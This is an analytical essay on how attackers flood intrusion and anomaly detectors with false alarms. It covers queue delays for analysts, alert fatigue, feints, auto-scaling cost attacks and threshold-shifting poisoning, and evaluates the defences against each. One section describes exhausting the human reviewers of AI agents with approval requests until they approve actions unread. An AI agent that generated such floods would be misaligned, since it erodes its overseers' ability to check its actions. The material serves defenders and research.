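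One test used a recorded flood from a hacking competition against a system with about 1,600 signatures. The flood sent around 7,343 packets a second, and the system produced 300,741 alerts. If each packet raised one alert, the system produced them all in about 41 seconds. Analysts at an imaginary company would need about 250 days to examine them.

Snort's developers responded in version 1.8 by tracking connections, so the system could ignore packets made to look like part of a connection that had never been opened. To trigger many of the rules, an attacker now had to send at least three packets and find a computer on the monitored network that would reply. This made a flood of false alarms harder to produce but did not prevent it, because some real attacks consist of a single packet and some protocols have no connections to track.

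An anomaly detector has no published list of signatures to copy, so an attacker has to work out what the detector treats as unusual, perhaps by studying a similar system or observing the detector's responses. He may not need to know much, though, since he only has to produce harmless traffic strange enough to be flagged.

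## What does a flood of false alarms do to analysts?

A flood of false alarms means analysts take longer to reach genuine alerts, and if there are more alerts than they can examine, some go unexamined. Analysts may also pay less attention to the alerts they do examine. Simple arithmetic gives a reasonable estimate of the delay and the number of unexamined alerts, but a decline in attention is much harder to measure.

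### How long does a genuine alert wait?

The imaginary company's analysts can examine 1,200 alerts a day, or 50 an hour, and normally receive 1,090. They can keep up, but a queue still forms whenever several alerts arrive close together. Suppose that alerts arrive independently of each other, that each takes 72 seconds to examine, and that the team works through them in order of arrival. A standard formula from queueing theory then gives the average wait before an analyst opens an alert:

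W = ρ ÷ (2μ(1 − ρ))

Here μ is the number of alerts the team can examine in an hour, and ρ is the load, the number of alerts that arrive in an hour divided by μ. The formula treats the whole team as one examiner.

| Extra false alarms a day | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 95.0% | 11 minutes |
| 100 | 99.2% | 71 minutes |
| 109 | 99.9% | 12 hours |
| 110 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

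A hundred extra false alarms increase the number of alerts by only 9%, but they use up most of the analysts' spare capacity, so alerts wait twelve times as long on average.

These are long-run averages. At a load of 99.2%, the queue takes weeks to reach its average length, so a one-day flood would cause a much shorter delay. But alerts that arrive in bursts wait far longer than the formula predicts. If the company's ordinary alerts came in batches of 50, the average wait would be more than five hours even without an attack.

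An attacker can exploit this by triggering 100 false alarms at once. The team needs two hours to get through them, so a genuine alert that arrives just afterwards has to wait at least that long. Because the day's total stays within the team's capacity, it would look only slightly high. An intruder who can finish within two hours may not need a larger flood.

### Harmless messages that look hostile

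Ahsan and Liu simulated this kind of delay after fooling four detectors for industrial networks. The messages in their study used MQTT, a protocol in which sensors send readings to a server that forwards them to subscribers. The attacker controls a device on the network and sends ordinary sensor readings padded with blank characters. The padding leaves the reading intact but changes the message's length and several network-level values that depend on it. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works or what data it was trained on.

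All four detectors were neural networks trained on Edge-IIoTset, a public data set with benign traffic and 14 types of attack. They learned from labelled attacks, so they are not anomaly detectors in the strict sense. About a fifth of the benign packets used MQTT and none of the attacks did, and the detectors classified essentially all of the data set's own MQTT messages correctly, with great confidence. Ahsan and Liu then set up a small laboratory network and sent 83,016 padded messages:

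| Detector | Padded messages flagged | Share of these flagged with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DCNNBiLSTM | 80.19% | 95% |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | 100% | 8% |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | 100% | 91% |
| Hybrid CNN-LSTM | 100% | 94% |

The last detector takes no MQTT-specific values as input, so it must have reacted to the network-level values.

The padded messages were about five times as far from ordinary MQTT messages as real attacks were, measured on the detectors' inputs. An anomaly detector trained only on benign traffic would therefore probably flag them too, although Ahsan and Liu did not test one. Some of the difference may be due to a change of network, because the ordinary messages came from the original data set and the padded ones from the new laboratory network. Still, message length had the most influence on the first detector's wrong verdicts, which suggests that the padding mattered.

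Ahsan and Liu then simulated a team that can examine 120 alerts an hour and receives between 115 and 119. False alerts made up between 0.8% and 16% of the total. The wait for genuine alerts rose from 56 to 154 seconds in simulations of one hour, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours in simulations of one day. The pattern was similar for teams that could examine 60, 80 or 240 alerts an hour at a load of 97.5%.

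The one-day waits are hard to believe. The paper calls them both "average" and "cumulative", but neither description fits. At a load of 97.5%, the formula gives an average wait of 9.75 minutes, and even at 99.2% it gives only about 30 minutes. If 9.49 hours were the total wait for the roughly 2,800 alerts that arrive in a day, each alert would have waited only 12 seconds on average, less than in the one-hour simulations, even though the queue had much more time to build up. The unit may be wrong, since an average of 9.49 minutes would fit the formula well. In that case, the attack lengthened the average wait by about two minutes, not the two hours the paper reports.

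The increase is also puzzling because, as Ahsan and Liu describe the simulation, the total number of alerts stays fixed and false alerts replace genuine ones. The team's workload is then unchanged, so the queue should not get longer. Perhaps the program added the false alerts to the genuine ones instead.

The simulated loads, between 95.8% and 99.2%, are also very high for what Ahsan and Liu call normal conditions. At lower loads, a few false alerts add little to the wait. If the team received only 60 alerts an hour, the average wait would be 15 seconds, and ten more alerts an hour would raise it to 21 seconds. At 117 alerts an hour, two more would raise it from about 10 minutes to 30.

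In another respect, the simulation may greatly understate the attack. The scenario has 50,000 devices that each send one message a second. If the attacker controlled 1% of them and a detector flagged 80% of their messages, it would raise about 400 false alerts a second, or 1.4 million an hour, unless software grouped them. A team that can examine 120 alerts an hour would never see most of these.

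### Alerts that nobody examines

When alerts arrive faster than analysts can examine them, the backlog keeps growing. The company's team can normally examine 110 more alerts a day than it receives. If an attacker added 10,000 false alarms in one day, 9,890 alerts would still be waiting at the end of that day, and the team would need 90 days to clear them. In practice, the analysts would have to leave most of them unexamined.

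If they pick alerts at random and examine as many as they can, they see the following:

| Extra false alarms | Total alerts | Share examined | True alerts examined, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,190 | 100% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 2,090 | 57% | 52 |
| 10,000 | 11,090 | 11% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 101,090 | 1.2% | 1 |

The detector still flags 90 of the 100 malicious events throughout, so a test of the detector alone would not reveal the problem.

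An attacker can therefore use a flood of false alarms to hide a specific event that he can't disguise, such as his login. His purpose is then as narrow as in a targeted attack, however many false alarms he causes. An analyst has a 90% chance of seeing an alert about the attacker's login on an ordinary day, but only about a 10% chance during the flood of 10,000.

A flood is less effective at hiding an intrusion that leaves many traces. If the intrusion consists of ten events, and the detector flags each one independently with a probability of 90%, the analysts have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the alerts during the flood of 10,000 false alarms. The attacker would need about 100,000 false alarms to lower that chance to 10%, and would have to keep the flood going for as long as he is active. But seeing one alert may not be enough for the analysts to recognise the intrusion, especially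 if they have no time to look for related events.

Real analysts don't choose alerts at random, which can help or hurt the attacker. If the false alarms closely resemble one another, an analyst may dismiss thousands of them together. If the team can dismiss 9,500 of the 10,000 this way, it has 1,590 alerts left and time to check about three-quarters of them, including 68 of the 90 true ones. But if the attacker can make the real intrusion resemble the false alarms, the analysts might dismiss it along with them.

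The team could also try to check all 11,090 alerts a day, but it would then have about 8 seconds for each instead of 72. Whether the analysts would still recognise the true alerts depends on how well they judge under time pressure.

### Do analysts pay less attention?

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows exposure to many alerts, most of them false. It could make analysts miss more attacks even when they open every alert.

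Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and 2 disagreed. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and 4 disagreed.

The interviewees distinguished false alarms, which are not caused by any security-related event, from "benign triggers", which correctly match a rule but have an innocent explanation. For example, a tool may warn about an outdated version of Java that the organisation needs for an old system. The interviewees said that most of what people call false positives are benign triggers.

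This distinction may explain a contradiction between studies. Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem, contrary to what most researchers believed. If some analysts count only alarms that have no cause, they will report far fewer false positives than a researcher who counts every alert about a benign event. But both kinds of alarm take up an analyst's time and can delay the response to a genuine alert.

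Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alarms as tedious work that can cause burnout and eventually desensitisation. They relied on what practitioners told them and did not measure attention. They also recruited participants through senior managers rather than at random, and five of the seven centres were in the UK.

Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. A detection tool that Target had installed months earlier flagged the attackers' malicious software. The company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool. The case shows that ignoring an alert can do as much harm as failing to detect an attack, but it does not establish that earlier false alarms made the team ignore this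 one.

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes an experiment that tests this more directly by varying the share of false alarms. Each of the 51 participants judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone appears to log in from two distant cities in less time than the trip would take. Such an alert might be a false alarm because the user's traffic passes through a server abroad. False alarms made up half of the alerts in one group and 86% in the other.

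On average, 75% of the participants in the first group judged each alert correctly, and 76% in the second. Only 7 of the second group's 50 alerts were true alarms, so its average mostly reflects how well people recognised false ones. A participant who dismissed every alert would have scored 86% while missing all the true alarms, so the similar averages don't show that the extra false alarms had no effect.

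Roden and Layman used these averages to check whether their alerts were good test material, not to measure how many attacks people missed. The experiment was also too short to show much about fatigue. Participants had no time limit and typically finished all 50 alerts in about 16 minutes. An analyst who has dismissed false alarms for months may behave differently. Roden and Layman don't describe the participants as professional analysts.

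Roden and Layman cite older work from outside computer security to support the claim that people perform worse when true events are rare and false alarms are common. They cite a 1984 book by Breznitz on the psychology of false alarms and a 2000 study by Bliss and Dunn on mistrust of alarms. These findings make alert fatigue plausible, but they may not fully apply to security analysts, who can usually look up more information about an alert before deciding, whereas some other alarms demand an immediate response.

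In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 employees of a security operations centre on alarms from their own workplace. The participants decided correctly whether an alarm indicated a real problem in 83% of cases, but they could rarely give a correct justification. The study shows that analysts can misjudge alarms they do open, but it did not vary the number of false alarms, so it can't show whether a flood makes analysts less accurate.

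This adds another factor to the calculation:

attacks recognised = malicious events × detection rate × share examined × share recognised

If the company's analysts recognised 83% of the true alerts they opened, they would recognise about 75 of the day's 100 malicious events without a flood, and about 8 if a flood added 10,000 false alarms. The 83% is only a substitute for the rate on true alerts, because Moosmann and colleagues calculated it for true and false alarms together.

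If fatigue then reduced the share recognised from 83% to 55%, the company would miss about 25 more attacks on an ordinary day but only about 3 more during the flood, when analysts can't examine most alerts. Fatigue therefore matters most when analysts still have time to open everything. An attacker who wanted to cause fatigue might do better with a modest number of false alarms over several months than with one large flood. But none of these studies measured how many false alarms that would take, or how quickly analysts' attention would recover.

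### Feints and interruptions

An attacker can also distract analysts with real but unimportant attacks. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) calls these attacks feints. In its example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login attempts cause so many alerts that the operators don't deal with the temperature alert in time.

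Their model covers interruptions as well as capacity. An operator examines one alert at a time but may switch to a newer one before finishing. Each new alert also adds to his stress. Moderate stress improves his efficiency and too much reduces it, a pattern psychologists call the Yerkes–Dodson law. An overloaded operator takes longer over each alert, which leaves more time for another to interrupt him.

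Huang and Zhu's proposed remedy, RADAMS, makes the next few alerts less noticeable, for example by showing them in a light colour or turning off their sound. The program learns from the operator's results how many alerts to mute, depending on the source and apparent importance of the alert the operator is examining.

The mathematics is simplest if the operator abandons an alert as soon as a new, unmuted one arrives. Let β be the rate at which alerts arrive, d the time he needs for the current alert, and m the number of alerts that the program mutes. If alerts arrive independently, then

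chance of enough time = e^(−βd) × (1 + βd + (βd)² ÷ 2! + … + (βd)^m ÷ m!)

This is the probability that no more than m alerts arrive before he finishes. Suppose he needs 20 seconds and a new alert arrives every 10 seconds on average. Without muting, he has a 14% chance of finishing. If the program mutes the next three alerts, the chance rises to 86%, but an attacker who then doubles the arrival rate cuts it to 43%. The operator may also never open the muted alerts, one of which may be about the real attack.

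Huang and Zhu tested RADAMS on simulated operators. They gave each outcome a value in dollars, such as a reward of $500 for identifying a real attack on physical equipment, a reward of $100 for one on a computer system, and a cost of $300 for each alert that the operator leaves unopened or unfinished. The "risk" is the expected total cost over time, with later costs counting for less:

| Alert under examination | Risk without muting | Risk with muting | Reduction |
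|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equipment, low importance | $1,377 | $1,153 | 16% |
| Physical equipment, high importance | $1,527 | $1,221 | 20% |
| Computer system, low importance | $1,378 | $1,154 | 16% |
| Computer system, high importance | $1,620 | $1,358 | 16% |

The paper's headline claim of "as much as 20%" is the best of four results, and it describes a fall in simulated costs, not in the number of missed attacks. In this test, the best policy was always to mute the next three alerts, the most the program allowed, so a fixed rule would have done just as well. When Huang and Zhu raised the cost of leaving an alert unfinished, the program chose smaller numbers for less important alerts.

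Muting also stopped reducing the risk once feints made up more than 80% of all attacks, if a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack. At the imaginary company, false alarms already make up 92% of alerts on an ordinary day and would make up 99% during the flood of 10,000. The model doesn't match the company's situation exactly, but it suggests that muting would help least in the largest floods.

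An attacker with a limited budget does not always gain by adding feints. When each feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, a higher share of feints always increased the risk to the defender. When each cost half as much, the attacker did the most damage with about equal numbers of feints and real attacks, because every feint left less money for real attacks. A defender could therefore benefit from making false alarms more expensive to cause, even without preventing them entirely.

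### Can automated triage remove the limit?

Software that filters or ranks alerts could let the same team handle more false alarms. Suppose the company buys a filter that removes 90% of false alarms and 5% of true alerts. With 10,000 extra false alarms, the analysts would receive about 1,185 alerts, which is just within their capacity. They would see 85 or 86 of the 90 true alerts, instead of the 10 they would see without the filter.

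An attacker could respond with ten times as many false alarms. The filter would then pass on about 10,200 alerts, and the analysts would again see only about 10 of the true ones. The filter therefore raises the number of false alarms an attacker needs roughly tenfold, which may be enough against one who has trouble producing them.

The calculation also assumes that the filter works equally well on the attacker's alerts. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues tested whether an attacker could mislead NoDoze, a tool that ranks alerts by how unusual the surrounding events are. They gave it 100 true alerts and 100 false ones. When the attacker added innocuous activity to each attack, NoDoze ranked all the false alerts above all the true ones. The test covered one tool and one data set, and it assumed that the attacker had a good idea of the scores NoDoze gives to false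 alerts.

On an ordinary day, such a ranking would only delay the company's true alerts, because the analysts get through all 1,090 alerts. During a flood, they would examine only the top 1,200 and never reach the true ones. Choosing alerts at random would be safer, since each true alert would still have an 11% chance of being examined.

A flood could also affect how a triage tool learns. Huang and Zhu mention research that derives triage rules from records of analysts' work. If a tool learned from decisions analysts made during a flood, its training data would include their hurried dismissals, and it might keep dismissing similar alerts after the flood ended.

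How much triage people can hand over to automated systems depends partly on trust. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed that a person has to take part in detecting and first analysing possible security events, and 2 disagreed. The survey is several years old, and it recorded opinions about automated systems, not how well they performed. A test could show that a tool increases the number of alerts analysts can handle only if it counted the true alerts the tool loses as well as the false ones it removes, and included an attacker who tries to mislead the tool.

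### Exhausting the people who supervise AI agents

Automation can also create work for human reviewers. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, has had an entry called *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* since 2021. According to the entry, an attacker can use chaff, meaning data that cause extra detections, to make analysts waste time reviewing and correcting a system's wrong conclusions. Rubinstein and colleagues used "chaff" differently, for traffic that poisons a detector's training data.

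The catalogue's version 2026.07 extends this technique to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An attacker can provoke an agent into producing many minor events to audit, or many actions that need human approval. MITRE rates the technique as "Feasible" and many others as "Demonstrated" or "Realized", and the entry cites no incidents. The older part of the technique is well established for signature-based detectors, since Stick could flood their operators with alerts in 2001.

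The queue formula applies to these reviewers too. If a reviewer can check 20 actions an hour and receives 18, each action waits about 14 minutes on average. If an attacker causes three more requests every two hours, the average wait rises to almost an hour. A delayed intrusion alert lets the intruder carry on, but a delayed approval holds up legitimate work because the agent has to stop until it gets an answer. The reviewer may then feel pressure to approve requests without reading them, which would give an attacker a chance to get a harmful action approved.

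## What resources do false alarms divert?

Many alerts trigger an action before any analyst reads them. A firewall may block the sender, a playbook may cut a computer off from the network, a cloud service may add or remove machines, and a factory's control system may stop a production line. If the alert is false, the action may block a customer or leave an employee unable to work, and someone has to leave other work to undo it.

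During a flood of false alarms, automatic responses act immediately on a genuine alert that an analyst might not reach for hours, but they also act on every false alarm.

### What does each error cost?

A simple model adds up the costs of the two kinds of error:

total cost = false alarms × cost of each response + misses × cost of each loss

Suppose an intruder hides one login at the imaginary company and then causes a loss of $100,000. The table uses made-up costs for three responses to show how many false alarms would cost the company the same amount.

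| Response to a false alarm | Cost of each response | False alarms that cost $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst spends 72 seconds on it | $1 | 100,000 |
| A playbook disconnects an employee's computer for half an hour | $20 | 5,000 |
| A control system stops a production line | $5,000 | 20 |

An indiscriminate attack that caused 10,000 false alarms would cost $10,000 if analysts handled them all and $200,000 if the playbook did. The single miss costs more than the false alarms in the first case and less in the second. The two would cost the same if each response cost $10.

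The figure for analysts is too simple, because they don't have time for 10,000 extra alerts. If they picked alerts at random during such a flood, about 80 of the day's 90 true alerts would go unexamined. Those 80 would in effect be misses, and at an average loss of $500 each they would cost $40,000. When people handle the alerts, most of the cost of a large flood may come from misses.

A playbook has no such limit, but its total cost may not be proportional to the number of false alarms. Ten false alarms about the same computer might disconnect it only once, while a single false alarm about a server that everybody uses could cost far more than $20. An attacker who knows which responses are expensive may need very few false alarms to cause a large loss. For example, stopping the production line 20 times would cost $100,000 but raise the company's false-positive rate only from 0.1% to 0.102%.

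### Attacks on cloud auto-scaling

Experiments on cloud services have measured the cost of unwanted automatic responses. Many services use auto-scaling, which adds machines when the load rises and removes them when it falls. This can keep a website running during a denial-of-service attack, but the owner must pay for the machines that serve the attacker's requests. Researchers call an attack that exploits this "economic denial of sustainability".

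Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides (2017), in *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms*, argued that auto-scaling doesn't always protect a service's performance. In their Yo-Yo attack, the attacker sends a burst of requests until the service has added machines, waits until it has removed them, and starts again. Each burst overloads the service because new machines take time to start. After the burst, the owner pays for idle machines.

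Cohen Gadol (2016), in *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, calculated the damage to a medium-sized online business. Ten machines handle 10,000 requests a minute, and the attacker adds 20,000 during each burst. The service takes one minute to react and two more to start the new machines, and it takes equally long to remove them. A cycle therefore lasts six minutes, and the attacker sends traffic for three of them. The owner starts paying for the extra machines as soon as the service orders them, after the first minute. If k is the attacker's traffic divided by normal traffic, here 2, then on average

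extra machines = k × share of the cycle in which the owner pays for them = 2 × 5/6, or 167%

extra load on each machine = k × share of the cycle before they work = 2 × 3/6, or 100%

A constant flood would add 200% more machines and cause almost no lasting overload, but the attacker would have to send twice as much traffic. The Yo-Yo attack does less damage if the service adds one machine at a time, in which case it adds about 100% more machines and 30% more load. Cohen Gadol also tried the attack on Amazon's cloud, where the number of machines rose as the model predicted and response times followed a pattern similar to that of the predicted load.

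Newer systems can respond faster. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud applications, can start another copy of a program in under 30 seconds if its existing machines have room. Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021), in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, tested on Google's cloud whether this was enough to stop the attack. They alternated ten minutes of attack traffic, at 20 times the normal rate, with 20 minutes of quiet. The system grew from 4 machines to 32 and kept the extra ones for more than ten minutes after each burst. On average, the attack added five times the original number of machines. A constant flood added seven times the original number, but used three times as much traffic. Faster start-up reduced the delays, with average response times rising by 115%, compared with 166% for a service without Kubernetes.

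The damage also depends on how the cloud provider charges. In *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*, Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attacked a test version of an online shop while simulated customers used it. They considered the plain Yo-Yo attack too regular to escape notice, so their attacker sent two-minute bursts whenever the shop had begun to reduce its computing capacity but was still using at least five units. They tried three attack strengths, each double the previous one. The table shows the shop's charges for an hour under attack as a multiple of its charges for an hour without one.

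| Attack strength | Bursty customers, billed by the minute | Bursty customers, billed on an hourly average | Random customers, billed by the minute | Random customers, billed on an hourly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| Middle | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Strongest | 2.63 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.54 |

Billing on a rolling hourly average smooths out short bursts, so it usually limited the damage. Two of the multiples are below 1, probably because ordinary variation between the hours was larger than the effect of the attack. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence.

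Larger attacks did not always add more to the bill per unit of traffic. With random customers billed by the minute, the strongest attack used about seven times as much traffic as the weakest but added only about four times as much to the bill. With bursty customers, the strongest attack used eight times as much traffic and added about 21 times as much to the bill, probably because the attacker's bursts came on top of the customers' own.

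None of these attacks misled a learned detector. In the experiments, auto-scaling followed a rule based on processor load, and the load really was high. The experiments show how much repeated responses can cost, but not how easily an attacker could fool an anomaly detector into triggering them. Chamberlain and colleagues write that such attacks could bankrupt a victim, but they measured only an hour's charges in a test system. MITRE includes a similar attack on AI services, *Cost Harvesting*, in its ATLAS catalogue, but rates it only as "Feasible".

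### When a learned model controls the response

In *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected a learned detector to a website's auto-scaling. The detector looked for visitors scanning the site for pages such as the administrator's login, and sent their later requests to a decoy server. If attacks exceeded a set share of recent requests, the system also cut the maximum number of copies of the site from five to one, to keep the attacker from running up the bill.

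Attacks made up 12% of the 200,000 requests in the main tests. When the trigger was 10%, the system cut its capacity and returned an average of 1,434 server errors, compared with 489 when the trigger was 20% and it kept its capacity. The decoy server received attack traffic in both tests, so most of the extra errors probably came from the cut in capacity. Two runs with attacks at 3% of requests and the trigger at 1% produced even more errors, 1,755 and 1,845, so a smaller attack can do more damage if the trigger is too sensitive.

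The attacks in this experiment were real and the detector recognised them, so the errors came from the response to real attacks, not from false alarms. But a false alarm would trigger the same response, so an attacker who got enough harmless requests flagged could make the site cut its own capacity. That might not be hard, because any request for a missing or forbidden page counted as abnormal in Chan and colleagues' training data. In their tests, however, the response caused only 1,434 errors, about 0.7% of all requests.

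Attackers have also misled a model that controls a mobile network in a laboratory. O-RAN is a design for mobile networks that lets programs from different companies help control the base stations. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested a program that classifies radio interference. The base station switches to a slower but more robust way of encoding data for one kind of interference, changes frequency for another, and does nothing if the signal is clean.

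In Sapavath and colleagues' simulation of a base station, a malicious program slightly altered the data before the classifier read them. The classifier had been right 99.9% of the time, but the stronger of two attack methods reduced its accuracy to zero by changing each pixel of the signal's image by up to 4%. At zero accuracy, every clean signal triggers an unnecessary response, and every real case of interference gets the wrong response or none. Error specificity matters here because each class triggers a different action, so the attacker may prefer one wrong class to another. The researchers report a significant loss of network capacity. Their attacker knew the classifier completely and had access to its data. The classifier learned from labelled examples of interference, so it isn't an anomaly detector.

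*An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) describes anomaly detectors that trigger countermeasures almost immediately against jamming and signalling storms, which are floods of the messages that phones use to connect. A false alarm could trigger the same countermeasures when neither is occurring.

An attacker can also divert resources without causing a false alarm. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), a malicious mobile cell reports false performance figures, so the network assigns it more than its fair share of users. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a classifier that assigns computing jobs to virtual machines. The attacker makes the classifier send too many jobs to machines with little capacity, which then drop critical work.

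### How false alarms become misses

The operator can change the detector to get rid of false alarms, but the change may help the attacker. Suppose the scores of the imaginary company's benign events follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of its malicious events follow N(4.37,1). A threshold of 3.09 gives the company its usual false-positive rate of 0.1% and detection rate of 90%.

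Now suppose an attack raises every benign score by 1, perhaps because poisoned training data have distorted the detector's model of normal behaviour. About 1.8% of benign events now score above the threshold, so the company gets about 18,300 false alarms a day. It can restore the usual 1,000 by raising the threshold to 4.09, but because the malicious scores haven't changed, the detection rate falls to 61% and the detector misses 29 more malicious events a day than before the attack.

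If the attacker raises the benign scores further and the operator keeps compensating, detection almost disappears:

| Rise in benign scores | False alarms at the old threshold | Threshold that restores 1,000 | Detection rate at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 18,300 | 4.09 | 61% |
| 2 | 137,800 | 5.09 | 24% |
| 3 | 464,100 | 6.09 | 4% |

Raising the threshold may still be the right decision. If the company kept it at 3.09 during the attack that raises scores by 1, its analysts could examine only about 7% of the alerts. If they picked these at random, they would see about 6 of the 90 true ones. At the higher threshold, they can examine every alert and see all 61 true ones. They would do about as well by leaving the threshold alone and examining the 1,200 alerts with the highest scores, which in effect raises the threshold.

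The cost model gives a slightly different threshold. Before the attack, raising the threshold slightly from 3.09 would remove about 190 false alarms for each extra miss, so 3.09 minimises total cost if a miss costs 190 times as much as a false alarm. With the same costs, the best threshold during the attack is about 3.86, which gives 2,130 false alarms and 30 misses a day. But the analysts cannot examine that many alerts, so the company would lean towards a threshold higher than 3.86.

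The operator may also forget to lower the threshold after the attack stops. If it stays at 4.09, false alarms drop to about 22 a day and precision rises from 8% to 74%. Analysts would probably be pleased with the detector, but it would miss 39 malicious events a day instead of 10.

An attacker who can't change everyone's scores might get a similar result by sending harmless events of his own. If he sent 10,000 a day that scored 5, the company would have to raise the threshold above 5 to stop the false alarms, unless it could filter out the events another way. The higher threshold would reduce the detection rate to about 26%.

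These misses are indiscriminate, since the attacker doesn't choose which malicious events escape detection. When the threshold moves to 4.09, the chance that any one of them escapes rises from 10% to 39%. This helps an intruder who wants to hide one login much more than one whose intrusion leaves many traces.

The calculation depends on bell-shaped scores and on an attack that shifts all benign scores equally. With real scores, the same rise in false alarms might reduce the company's detection by more or less than calculated. But an operator who reacts this way always risks extra misses.

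### When operators give up on a detector

An operator may eventually switch the detector off. This removes every false alarm and also misses all 100 malicious events. Ignoring the fixed costs, a detector is worth running only if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of its false alarms:

malicious events caught × cost of each loss > false alarms × cost of each response

If catching an event always prevents the loss, the company's detector normally saves more than it costs if a miss costs more than 11 times as much as a false alarm. During the attack that raises benign scores by 1, this break-even ratio rises to 203 if the company keeps the threshold at 3.09, but only to about 16 if it raises the threshold to 4.09, so the weakened detector may still be much better than none.

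People may give up on the detector without doing this calculation. At the old threshold, only about one alert in 200 would be genuine during the attack, so an analyst could spend hours on alerts without finding a real one. The company might first turn off automatic responses and require an analyst to approve each response. But analysts can examine only 1,200 of the 18,400 alerts, so this would delay or prevent most responses.

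Huang and colleagues likewise write that people who lose many legitimate messages to a spam filter are likely to disable it. They measured how much legitimate mail their attacks blocked, but not how many users would then disable the filter. In the RedHerring experiment, annotators became less likely to agree with the attack detector. This offers some indirect support for their claim, but nobody in that study had to decide whether to keep using the detector.

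MITRE's catalogue describes a broader version of the attack, called *Erode AI Model Integrity*. The attacker uses adversarial inputs to make a model perform badly, so that people lose confidence in it over time. The victim may then waste time and money trying to repair the system and doing by hand the work it was supposed to automate. MITRE rates this technique "Realized", a stronger rating than it gives to spamming a system with chaff. However, the entry cites no incidents, and the rating does not show that an operator has abandoned a detector because of such an attack.

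Cloud operators face a similar choice when attackers exploit auto-scaling. *Cyber-Storms Come from Clouds* (2019) calls it naive to turn off auto-scaling to avoid the extra charges, because the same attack would then overload the service directly. It adds that the costs might push companies to remove their services from the cloud, although this too is an argument, not a measured result. Switching off an intrusion detector is arguably riskier, because an overloaded website soon attracts complaints, while an intruder may go unnoticed for months.

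## Which defences work against which kind of attack?

An indiscriminate attack changes so many of a detector's verdicts that a defender can usually notice it by measuring the detector's overall behaviour. A targeted attack may change only one verdict, so the defender has to test the detector on the events the attack affects, limit how much any outsider can influence its training, or compare its verdicts with another detector's.

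### Counting alerts

The number of alerts per day is the easiest signal to measure. The imaginary company's detector raises 1,090 on average. If alerts arrive independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about 33. (The earlier figure of 32 assumed exactly a million events every day.) An attacker who adds 200 false alarms in a day raises the count by about six standard deviations. If the company investigates whenever the count is more than three standard deviations above average, it will almost certainly notice the attack, and chance alone will trigger an investigation only about once every two years.

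This check is useless against an intruder who hides one login, which lowers the expected count by only 0.9.

Real alert counts vary much more than a Poisson distribution predicts. If false alarms came in batches of 50, as in the earlier example, the 200 extra alerts would be less than one standard deviation. The underlying rate also changes with weekends, software updates and the habits of users. On the backbone network that Rubinstein's group studied, Huang and colleagues note, many small flows carried almost nothing most of the time and then produced large spikes. A changing rate adds to the variance:

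variance of the count = average count + variance of the underlying rate

If the company's expected number of alerts varied by 10% from day to day, the standard deviation would be 114, and 200 extra alerts would be only 1.8 standard deviations. An alarm set at three standard deviations would need 342 extra alerts, but the analysts can handle only 110 more, so an attacker could use up their spare capacity without triggering it. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays would remove some of the variation, but the company should also monitor the analysts' queue directly. If the company recalculates the average every week, an attacker can raise the count a little at a time without triggering the alarm.

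Separate counts for each customer can reveal a targeted attack that causes false alarms. A customer with 50 events a day normally gets a false alarm about once every 20 days. If an attacker gets all 50 events flagged, the company's total rises by only 1.5 Poisson standard deviations, but the customer's own count is plainly abnormal. If the company has 20,000 such customers, investigates any with four or more alerts in a day, and false alarms are independent, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 200 days. Separate counts don't reveal an attack that hides an event, because a customer's count is usually zero without an attack.

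A rise in alerts also doesn't show whether they are false, so the company needs other measurements. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning can usually be detected because it makes standard metrics such as precision, recall and F1 much worse. The company can estimate precision from the alerts its analysts close, but it can estimate recall only from tests with known attacks. Vassilev and colleagues also write that many defences try to stop poisoning during training, since this is better than discovering it in a detector already in use.

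### Testing each training item for harm

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues designed such a defence for SpamBayes, called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. (Vassilev and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "Region of Non-Interest", apparently by mistake.) The defender trains one filter on a small sample of mail and another on the same sample plus the message under test. He then runs both filters on held-out messages whose correct labels he knows:

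harm = errors with the message − errors without it

The defender averages the harm a message does to the filter over several training samples and leaves the message out of the training data if the harm is too large. Small samples help because one message then has a large effect on the filter.

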